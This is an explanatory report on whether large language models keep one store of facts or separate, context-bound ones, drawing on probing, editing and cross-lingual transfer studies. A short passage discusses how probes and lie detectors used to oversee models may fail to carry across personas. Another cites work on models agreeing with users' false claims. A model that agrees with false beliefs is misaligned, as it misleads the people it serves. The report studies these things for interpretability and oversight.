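# Do Large Language Models Hold One World Model or Many Context-Bound Ones?

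## The two pictures and how to tell them apart

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. They contain a great deal of information about the world, but how they hold it is less clear. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with the example of a model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, asserts the opposite. The model may have one record of the astronomy and produce Aristotle's lines even though they contradict it. Or it may have no view of the matter apart from the role it is playing, so that it believes one thing as the assistant and another as Aristotle.

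"Belief" here means an internal state that represents a claim as true and guides answers, reasoning and choices. The word implies nothing about consciousness. Sturgeon and colleagues use it similarly, as shorthand for measurements of the model's internals, how firmly the model defends a claim when challenged, and whether it reasons from that claim afterwards.

### From text prediction to an assistant

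A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This conditional distribution is written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The part after the bar is the context, which is everything the model has been given to read before it answers, including instructions and earlier turns of a conversation. Training compares each prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights, a huge set of numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. The weights stay fixed once training ends. To process a text, the model uses them to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer and token by token. The activations differ with every text, so asking a model to play Aristotle changes its activations but not its weights.

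A model that has only gone through this prediction phase is a base model. Predicting a story well requires keeping track of what the people in it want and know. In one example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a sensible ending depends on both people's aims. A persona is a character that a model can write as, with its own traits and apparent beliefs. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies helpful and accurate. The Assistant is therefore one persona among many, and Marks and colleagues distinguish it from the network that produces it.

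Researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to detect one property from the activations alone. The activations for one token at a given layer form a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed the LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and recorded the activations at the end of each. The activations for true and false statements fell into separate regions. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The result is a truth direction, and a new statement with activation x gets the score θ·x, which is high when x lies toward the true side.

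Such a probe might be tracking something simpler than truth, such as the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by using negated sentences. LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although that completion makes the sentence false. Across their negated city statements, truth and probability correlated at −0.63, so a direction that sorts those statements correctly cannot be following probability alone. Sturgeon and colleagues, who use probes of the same family, still allow that the readings may reflect coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

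The usual score for a detector of this kind is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here, a true statement) above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one with no information scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, so a detector that scores 0 still separates the cases perfectly, but with the labels swapped. Reversal occurs in practice. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction that separated true from false statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one is smaller, so a truth direction taken from either set would tend to rank the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both sets separated along a common direction.

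A probe can find information that the model never uses. Experimenters check for this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model is running and seeing whether its behavior changes. Marks and Tegmark got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false by intervening along the truth directions they had found. Directions from the simple subtraction had more effect than directions from other probing methods that classified about as well, so how accurately a direction classifies statements is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

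### One store or many, and at which level

On the integrated picture, a model has one store of facts that it uses in every persona, language and format. When it plays Aristotle, its record of the Earth's motion stays the same, and only how it uses that record changes. On the context-bound picture, what the model represents as true either is stored separately for each persona, language, format or conversation, or depends on them. We then can't say what the model believes about the Earth without specifying the context.

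An integrated model still has to represent other people's errors. It is a fact that Aristotle thought the Earth stands still, for example, and the model can use that fact to play him. Finding some trace of a motionless Earth in the activations during role-play would therefore do little to tell the two pictures apart. They differ on whether, during the role-play, the internal state that ordinarily marks a claim as true also marks the claim that the Earth stands still.

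A model could also fall between these two pictures. It might share well-known facts across contexts but keep obscure ones tied to the language or format in which it learned them, or it might have a common store of facts with an adjustment for each persona. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that truth directions of varying generality coexist in the same activations, from directions that separate true from false in almost every kind of statement to directions that do so in only one. If that is right, whether a model holds one world model or many is a matter of degree.

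The answer may also differ depending on whether the question is about what the weights store, what is active in a given context, or what the model outputs.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, call a model compartmentalized when it treats several presentations of the same content as partly or completely distinct, and so needs up to one representation for each. In the worst case, it learns the same thing twice and stores both copies in its weights. This may not show in the output. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare two small networks that generate the same image of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and builds the image from orderly, reusable parts. The other was trained by the standard method and builds it from a tangle of fragments. They call the tangled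 kind "fractured" and liken it to spaghetti code, in which copies of the same routine sit in different files. If a model uses one copy of arithmetic for calculus and another for physics, a better method learned for calculus will not carry over to physics. Their networks are tiny and generate images, so this remains a hypothesis for language models, but the skull example shows that uniform output can come from divided internal representations.

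The reverse also happens, when a model stores a fact but answers questions about it inconsistently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original article text up to that point. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. For example, a model may answer correctly that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports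 a related gap between activations and output in three models. A scoring method that used internal states ranked answers more accurately than any method that relied on what the models expressed, by an average relative margin of 40%.

So in the Aristotle case, the transcript clearly shows a division at the level of what the model says, but it doesn't show whether there is one at the other two levels.

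### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

The clearest argument for the context-bound picture starts from the training data. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas imagines an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe a set of propositions A, B-type authors believe a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who draws propositions from the set he or she believes. Nothing in the article identifies the author.

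A model trained on this encyclopedia should base its predictions on which kind of author is probably writing. Suppose for simplicity that A and B are the same size and do not overlap, and that authors pick propositions at random. A single A proposition rules out a B author and leaves an A author twice as likely as an O author, because O authors draw from A only half the time. After k propositions from A and none from B, the odds of an A author over an O author are 2ᵏ to 1, which is 32 to 1 after five. Now take a claim in A whose denial is in B. With the same weights throughout, the model gives the claim and its denial equal probability at the start of an article, but makes the claim five times as probable as the denial after one A proposition and 65 times as probable after five. If the article had opened with five B propositions instead, the model would have favored the denial just as strongly.

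Andreas ran the experiment by generating 10,000 documents of ten propositions each and training an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older type of network that carries a running summary of the text, called its hidden state, from one token to the next. When he sampled new documents from the trained network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. About two thirds of the samples were therefore individually coherent, but the collection as a whole contradicted itself, as the encyclopedia did. No author type was fixed at the start of a sample, and the first propositions generated influenced the rest.

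A linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. A perfect reader would also score about 98% under the simplifying assumptions above, if each token is one proposition, because it would err only on O-type articles that happened to open with five propositions from one side. The network therefore seems to have extracted nearly all the information about the author's type in those five tokens. The hidden state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the initial hidden state to the average for A-type articles, the network generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

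He draws the general conclusion in a footnote about research that attributes beliefs to whole models. He argues that if the corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition: "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context."

The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong. In the toy world neither A nor B is true, and the two are symmetrical, so the network gains nothing by marking one as correct. Real authors who disagree about the Sun agree about bread, doors and the days of the week, and they write about one world. A network could predict their text with less storage if it stored the shared part once and the disagreements as exceptions. That is a decent argument for something closer to the integrated picture, but it assumes that training finds the compact solution,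 and Howe and Wingate show that it may not. They encoded the same kind of English text in up to eight separate vocabularies, so that a network could in principle learn English once and reuse it. Networks of up to about a billion parameters largely failed to do so, and as a result they learned more slowly and made worse final predictions. These problems disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave corresponding words identical starting values in every vocabulary, which shows that a unified solution existed and ordinary training had missed it. They grant that the effect may fade in larger models.

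### Three tests

Neither argument settles how a real model is organized, and simply observing its answers won't either. Andreas describes a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a default prompt, a model answered roughly 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, although neither prompt contained information about the questions. A context-bound model could behave this way, but so could an integrated one, with the prompt determining whether the character reports what the store contains. An experiment can distinguish the two pictures only if it carries something from one context into another.

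| Test | Integrated picture predicts | Context-bound picture predicts | Level it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: teach a fact in one context, ask for it in another | The fact appears | The fact is missing or much weaker | Weights, seen through output |
| Shared probe: fit a probe in one context, apply it in another | AUROC stays high | AUROC falls toward 0.5, or below it | Activations |
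| Edit: change a belief in one context, check it in another | The belief changes in both | The old belief survives in the other | Weights |

Howe and Wingate report an outright failure on the transfer test. They trained 35-million-parameter networks on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as short biographies and as question-and-answer pairs. When the two formats had separate vocabularies, about 0% of what a network learned in one format was available in the other. Using invented people matters because a real fact might have appeared in both contexts during training and would then only seem to have transferred. A failed test can also mislead, because a crude test would not distinguish facts the model never stored for the second context from facts like those Calderon and colleagues found, which were encoded but out of reach.

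The shared probe will probably give intermediate results. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied the method to personas' preferences. Across the 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, a probe fitted to one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44, well above zero but well below one. Preferences should vary between personas even if facts do not, so this result provides little direct evidence about truth. Ying and colleagues warn that, in any test of this type, a probe may fail to carry over because training on one kind of example missed a general direction that does exist, and that a probe that carries over well does not rule out narrower directions alongside it.

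The edit test comes from work on correcting models after training. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) reasoned that if a system has beliefs, changing one should change what follows from it and leave the rest alone. If an edit changes the model's verdict on "A viper is a vertebrate", its verdict on "A viper has a brain" should change too, but its verdicts on "A viper is venomous" and "Chile is a country" should not. Their models had around 100 million parameters, which was small even then, and gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. They took for granted that a belief belongs to the model as a whole, an assumption Andreas rejects. One can test it by making the edit in English, or for the Assistant, and then checking for it in another language or persona. If the edit doesn't carry over, it may have changed only a habit of wording,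 so the follow-up questions about brains and venom are needed in the second context too.

Which picture is right matters to people who oversee AI systems, because several of their tools read or modify a model in one context and rely on the result in others. Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, since probes use activations the model already computes and so add very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them. Detecting lies is more demanding than detecting misuse, because it requires an internal state that stands for truth and keeps its meaning when the persona, language or conversation changes. If models are integrated, developers can calibrate a lie detector on facts they can check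 and then use it with some confidence where they can't. If models are context-bound, a reading that shows no lying by the Assistant is evidence only about the Assistant, and a false belief corrected there may still guide the model's behavior in other contexts.

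## The same fact learned in two languages

Translation is a clean version of the transfer test because it doesn't change whether a fact is true. By contrast, a model has a reason to answer questions about the Earth differently as Aristotle than as the Assistant, because the two disagree. If a model learns someone's birthplace from English text and can't give it in Spanish, the failure comes from how the model represents the fact.

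In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) ran this test on many small models that they trained from scratch on text they generated.

### Two invented languages

The models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but have only about 2 million parameters. The training text covers the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. Each "language" is a set of sentence templates made of random words, and the two languages share no template words. Names, cities and years are written the same way in both. With real languages, the equivalent would be "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin".

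Blum and colleagues stated between 0% and 30% of the facts in both languages and each remaining fact in only one. They tested the one-language facts in the same language, using phrasings held back from training, and in the other language, using all the phrasings. Training had included these phrasings with other people's names, so only the combination of name and phrasing was new in either test.

Models recalled over 99% of facts when asked in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% when asked in another language, so high recall within a language did not predict transfer. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, although it recalled both perfectly within a language. A model can therefore be integrated across languages for one kind of fact and divided for another.

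To see when the division arises, the team recorded the activations just before the answer and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared two models trained on the same facts, one with 8% of them in both languages and the other with 30%. For a period early in training, the 8% model's activations were similar mainly for sentences in the same language, even when the answers differed. The 30% model's activations were instead similar for sentences with the same answer, and it went on to transfer every fact, which the 8% model never did.

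Blum and colleagues summarize this in a unification score, which is an average over facts:

Unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the set of activations for one fact's phrasings in one language, and Y is the set for its phrasings in the other. The denominator compares phrasings within a single language, which shows how much the activations vary when only the wording changes. Suppose two English phrasings of a fact have a similarity of 0.90. If the English and Spanish phrasings have a similarity of 0.30, the score is 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33, and the model represents the fact very differently in the two languages. If they have a similarity of 0.85, the score is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, and changing the language alters the activations only slightly more than rewording the sentence does.

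Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with cross-language recall. A version based on gradients, the weight changes that each sentence would cause in training, reached 0.94. Some of this correlation may come from a common cause, since the share of facts stated in both languages also correlated strongly with transfer. The score also means little on its own at the very start of training, because an untrained network's activations vary no more between languages than within them, which gives a score of about 1. Blum and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by in-language accuracy when they used it to choose among stages of training.

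### What makes the languages separate

Blum and colleagues identify two causes. One is informativeness, or how well a text's language predicts its content. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can use the language to improve its guesses before it has learned where any particular person was born. To test this, the team took a dataset with few facts in both languages and added the same new events in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences. Cross-language recall was consistently worst in the exaggerated version. Evening out the frequencies improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages.

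The other cause is extractability, or how easy the language is to recognize. In the basic setup, any template word identifies the language. The team made the language harder to recognize by feeding the models single characters instead of whole words, so that a model had to combine evidence from many characters. They then made it easier by putting one language's templates in capitals. With the same facts and the same character-level input, models transferred more when both languages were in lower case.

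The proposed mechanism depends on the order of learning. Networks tend to first learn features that are easy to detect and that explain much of the data, and then learn finer distinctions. If language is such a feature, the model already separates its inputs by language when it starts learning individual facts, so it learns each fact separately in each language. On this account, stating facts in both languages helps partly because it makes language less predictive of the content.

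Howe and Wingate's results suggest that networks can learn the same content separately in each vocabulary even when knowing which vocabulary a text uses reveals nothing about its content. Their networks learned to translate between vocabularies almost perfectly, usually without merging them. But the vocabularies were maximally easy to tell apart and shared no names, unlike Blum and colleagues' languages. Informativeness probably makes separation more likely when the languages have some common ground, but networks may separate them anyway when there is none.

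There is less evidence that the account applies to larger models. Blum and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found that the more a language's vocabulary overlapped with that of English, the more consistently the models answered factual questions across the two languages. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. This is consistent with an explanation based on extractability, but languages that share vocabulary with English often resemble it in other ways.

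### Shared concepts in full-size models

The best case for a common store comes from tracing how a model computes its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activations down into features, components that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features led to the answer. They identified some parts of the computation as multilingual, and 20 of the 27 features in those parts were active in all three languages.

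They then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap needed features at six times their normal strength. These results are also selected successes, because the team found its method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

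A broader measurement by Lindsey and colleagues supports them. It compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Larger models may therefore unify languages better than the tiny ones.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that this common space favours English. They decoded the middle layers of four open models into words. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, English words such as "water" and "lake" appeared in those layers before the model produced the French words. For Mandarin text, the proportion of words that passed through English ranged from 41% in the most multilingual model to 71% in the least. Lindsey and colleagues describe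 the features in Haiku as truly multilingual, with English as the default output. Both descriptions involve a common representation, so the dispute matters less for this report's question than for the fairness of these systems to people who use other languages.

Schut and colleagues also looked at facts, using the capitals of countries. They supposed that the activations for "the capital of Canada" are a sum of two parts, one for Ottawa and one for English, and that the Dutch version has the same Ottawa part with a Dutch part added. Blending the two versions in any proportion should then leave Ottawa intact:

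α·h(Dutch) + (1 − α)·h(English) = h(Ottawa) + α·(Dutch part) + (1 − α)·(English part)

The blends behaved roughly as predicted. Accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, and what changed was the language of the answer.

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B the same European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers, about 98% or more of the sentences had representations closer to the average for their own language than to the average for another. They conclude that language organizes every layer, not just those nearest the input and output. But under the same sum, adding a constant French part to every French sentence would produce this separation even if the content parts were identical across languages. The result therefore rules out a middle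 layer with no trace of language, but leaves open whether the content is shared.

### Facts that do not cross

For less familiar facts, models' accuracy differs widely between languages. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* that several models correctly answer Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai is from, but get it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili. The team put about 800 such questions to 14 models in 13 languages. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language associated with the country, and 9.9% of the time otherwise. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the rates were 4.6% and 25.8%.

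Guessing could account for part of this gap. A model that defaults to "Saudi Arabia" when answering in Arabic will do well on Saudi subjects in Arabic and badly on them in other languages, even if it has stored nothing about those people. Informativeness would then affect the answer directly, in addition to any effect on storage.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled for both guessing and direct learning. They continued training an English-trained model on Persian text from which they had removed selected facts. They then tested 500 facts with multiple-choice questions that had five answers each. The wrong answers were close to the right one. For example, the wrong answers for a person's birthplace were cities from the region that the name suggests. The table gives accuracy in Persian on the facts that each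 model answered correctly in English.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Full text | 59.7% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 39.9% |
| With a similar amount of other text removed at random | 61.6% |

The last row shows that removing text in general did not reduce accuracy. Removing every mention of the subject leaves English as the main source of the fact, and accuracy is only 12.4 percentage points above that of the model with no Persian training. If a model that lacks a fact still picks the right answer 27.5% of the time, then about 17% of the facts transferred: (39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses.

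Transfer was close to the guessing rate for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in English, but reached 46–51% for those mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times. Persian is a hard case because it doesn't share a script with English, and the model has only 572 million parameters, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the largest current systems.

Frequency and script also affect recall in a normally trained model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked 1,197 facts in 12 languages during the training of OLMo-7B, an open model. A fact's frequency in the training text had a correlation of 0.93 with recall. Some facts that were rare in another language transferred from English, mostly early in training and for a limited set of relations involving names. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to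 a related language family. Recall in Greek, which is related to English, leveled off early, while recall in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving. Extractability would predict this, since a distinct script immediately identifies the language.

### How shared concepts and unshared facts coexist

These findings are compatible because a fact is a link between concepts, and a model can use the same concepts in two languages without using the same link. Suppose a model has one representation of Saudi Arabia and one of the relation "comes from", and uses both in every language. It still has to connect Rashed Al Shashai to them. Training on an Arabic sentence strengthens the connection from the internal state that the Arabic version of his name produces. If the English spelling produces a different state, it doesn't trigger that connection.

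Words such as "small" and "Ottawa" are common in every language, so training has many chances to align them. The blending experiment therefore provides little evidence about obscure facts. Different spellings can't fully explain why facts fail to transfer between languages. Blum and colleagues kept names identical across languages, and many of their models still failed to transfer facts, because the model's state just before the answer depended on the language of the surrounding words as well as on the name.

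Some facts that a model seems to lack in one language are stored but not readily recalled, like those Calderon and colleagues found. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked models about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. Letting a model reason in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. Telling it to consider where the fact came from, and then to work in a language of its choice, raised accuracy by 15 points with the same compute. Going through English raised it by 9. The models had no outside information, so the extra correct answers must have come from their weights.

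Skills, like facts, can be harder for a model to use in some languages. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) found that two small models mentioned and followed the complete winning strategy for the game of Nim much less often when playing in Arabic or Hebrew. Most mentions in those languages came from the few games in which a model switched to a Latin script partway through its reasoning.

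For many obscure facts, the model seems to have one copy, as in the integrated picture, but it can retrieve that copy reliably only from certain languages, as we would expect from the context-bound picture. An edit could therefore change the fact in one language but not in another.

### Would personas and genres separate too?

Blum and colleagues varied only the language, so applying their two causes to other contexts, such as personas, is an inference. Knowing who is speaking doesn't help to predict claims on which nearly everyone agrees, so a model has little reason to learn them separately for each character. It helps a lot with disputed claims, such as whether the Earth moves. Some speakers are also much easier to recognize than others. Special tokens mark the Assistant's turns in a conversation, whereas a model may need several sentences to work out an anonymous author's views, as Andreas's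 network did. Separation should therefore be most likely for disputed claims made by clearly marked characters.

There are two reasons to doubt that this would amount to separate world models. First, an integrated model could give the same answers on disputed claims by using its record of who believes what. Second, the separation that Blum and colleagues observed happened early in training from scratch, whereas the Assistant is introduced in post-training, after the network has formed its representations, and may simply inherit them. However, Blum and colleagues warn that the language feature remains in the network after it stops being useful, and that later training may come to rely on it again.

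Some experiments test the effect of genre directly, although none varies how well the genre predicts the content. Howe and Wingate found that small networks trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. When they added the same facts as question-and-answer pairs, recall fell to 51.5% if each format had its own vocabulary and to 18.8% if the formats shared one. Sharing a vocabulary made recall worse because the two formats competed for the same limited capacity. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models trained on fact sheets about fictional events memorized most of the sheets but did worse on multiple-choice questions than models trained on more varied documents.

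Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguished storing a fact from being able to retrieve it. They trained one copy of a 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of invented countries written as plain statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned new capitals from statements only. Both completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy that had only ever seen statements scored 0%, and the other scored 97.7%.

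The statement-only copy had still stored the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced its activations just before the answer with those from the statement prompt, accuracy on the list entry rose from 0% to 96.3%. Practice with currencies worked nearly as well as practice with other capitals, so the successful copy had learned a general way to retrieve its stored facts. Large models have practiced moving between most common genres, so this kind of failure should be rarer in them. No one has yet run an equivalent experiment on personas. It would teach a model invented facts through one character and then ask for those facts through another, while varying how well the first character's identity predicts the facts and how clearly the text marks that identity.

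## Naming a banana's color and checking a claim about it

"What color is a banana?" and "Is a banana yellow?" share a language and genre and depend on the same fact, but the first asks the model to name the color and the second asks it to check one. People who can do one can normally do the other, because they use the same knowledge for both. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the second request and found no clear sign that it works out the color first.

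### How an attention head compares two words

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another's. For each pair of positions, a head computes a score that affects how much the later position takes from the earlier one:

score = (activations at later position)ᵀ · W · (activations at earlier position)

W is a grid of weights in that head. Since activations are approximately a sum of features, the score splits into a sum too, with one term for each pair of features. If the later word is "yellow" and the earlier one is "banana", one term shows how much that pair raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues used these terms to explain why a head attends to a particular word. Other weights in the head determine what it copies from that word.

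### The banana circuit

When instructed to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes". If the prompt says red instead of yellow, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues traced both answers backwards through the model. "Yes" came from features for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. The researchers had expected the model to compute the banana's color and then compare it with the stated one.

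Both paths led back to features on the word "banana". The verdicts differed because different attention heads carried the information, not because of differences between those features. Concordance heads carried it when the color was yellow, and discordance heads carried it when the color was red. In concordance heads, pairing banana with yellow raises the attention score and pairing it with red lowers it, while discordance heads do the reverse. The stated color therefore determines which group attends to "banana", and that group activates the features for a true or a false statement.

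The team tested this by steering. In the yellow prompt, they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, but only in the input these heads received at the color word. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the model's answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads had a stronger effect.

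Flipping "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than flipping "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a claim, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the answer is far too large.

The same heads also help to check "18+5=23?". The relevant features at "23" represent numbers spaced five apart, and they match the "5" in the sum. When the question is "18+6=23?", they conflict with the "6", and Haiku answers "No". Again the team found no clear evidence that the model computes the total and compares it with 23. They call their account of these heads preliminary, and it is unknown how many other kinds of claim the heads can check.

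### What does a book think?

Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, drew a much broader lesson in MIT Technology Review in January 2026. He compared a model that contradicts itself to a book in which pizza is the best food on page 5 and pasta is the best on page 17. He said it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!" The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* repeats the comparison and says that the mechanisms Claude uses to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm it "aren't connected to each other".

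The paper doesn't establish that. Its correctness experiments used yes-or-no prompts, so they show how Haiku checks a banana's color but not how it names the color. Even if the two mechanisms are separate, they may use the same stored knowledge, just as a phone's spell-checker and autocomplete can be different programs that share a word list.

The association between bananas and yellow may be stored in the weights of the checking heads, in which case the model may have a second record that it uses only for checking. Alternatively, earlier layers may have already added something about yellow to the activations at "banana". The heads would then only need to compare this with the claimed color, and the mechanism for naming the color could use the same information. The second possibility seems more likely, because heads that check both fruit and sums probably don't contain their own list of facts.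 Kamath and colleagues also found that pairs of features tend to get positive scores in concordance heads and negative ones in discordance heads, as we would expect from general-purpose comparison.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) traced how four small open models compute sums and how they check them. The models read solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and judged whether they were valid. To do this, they relied heavily on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the equation's result with those of the final answer, whereas they computed the sum mainly in higher layers. They can therefore miss an error when both numbers are wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". When given pairs of prompts, one with this kind of error and one with a correct solution, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both correctly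 only 12% of the time, although it always got the sum right when it had to complete the equation itself.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then took activations from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, and added them at layer 1. Accuracy rose by about 81 percentage points, so the model could evidently use the computed sum for checking once it arrived early enough. The two mechanisms were separate in that checking ran too early to use the sum, which is a much weaker separation than having two incompatible representations of arithmetic.

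Contradictions can also arise after a model has reached a judgment. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the choice was between similar and dissimilar. Across five open models, they found that ratings and yes-or-no verdicts shared a set of components in the middle and late layers, followed by separate components for each answer format, and they trace the inconsistency to the separate components. But both formats ask for an evaluation, so this is little evidence about whether naming and checking share any components.

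Shared heads are also weaker evidence for a shared store than they may seem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the heads most involved in judging isolated claims with those most involved in responding to users who assert something false. Across twelve open models, typically about two thirds of the heads were the same. But many of these shared heads were also involved in agreeing or disagreeing with opinions that have no factual answer, and for opinions they wrote information in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one they used for factual claims. The same head can therefore carry different content in different tasks, and a probe that works on one task may fail on another.

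Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy on factual claims barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so the model must have had another way to evaluate facts.

### When the two answers come apart

Batson's comparison gets more support from an experiment in which models accepted two answers as correct but named only one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The training text contained only statements, and the tests asked the models both to name answers and to check proposed ones. The models learned to check facts before they could name them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to name the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more gradually.

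Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences with new answers and continued training. When asked to name the answer, the models switched to the new one and almost never gave the old one. But when asked to check a claim, they accepted both answers, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. This edit test compared two ways of asking, and the old belief survived in one of them, as the context-bound picture predicts.

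But a single store could produce the same result. For example, it might link the disease to the new cure with a strength of 0.9 and to the old cure with 0.6. When naming a cure, the model would pick the strongest link, so it would give only the new one. When checking a cure, it might accept any link stronger than 0.5, so it would accept both. This would also explain why checking comes before naming in training, since a link can be strong enough to pass a check before it is the strongest. Accepting both cures is also not always a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures and the new training text contained no statement that the old answers were wrong.

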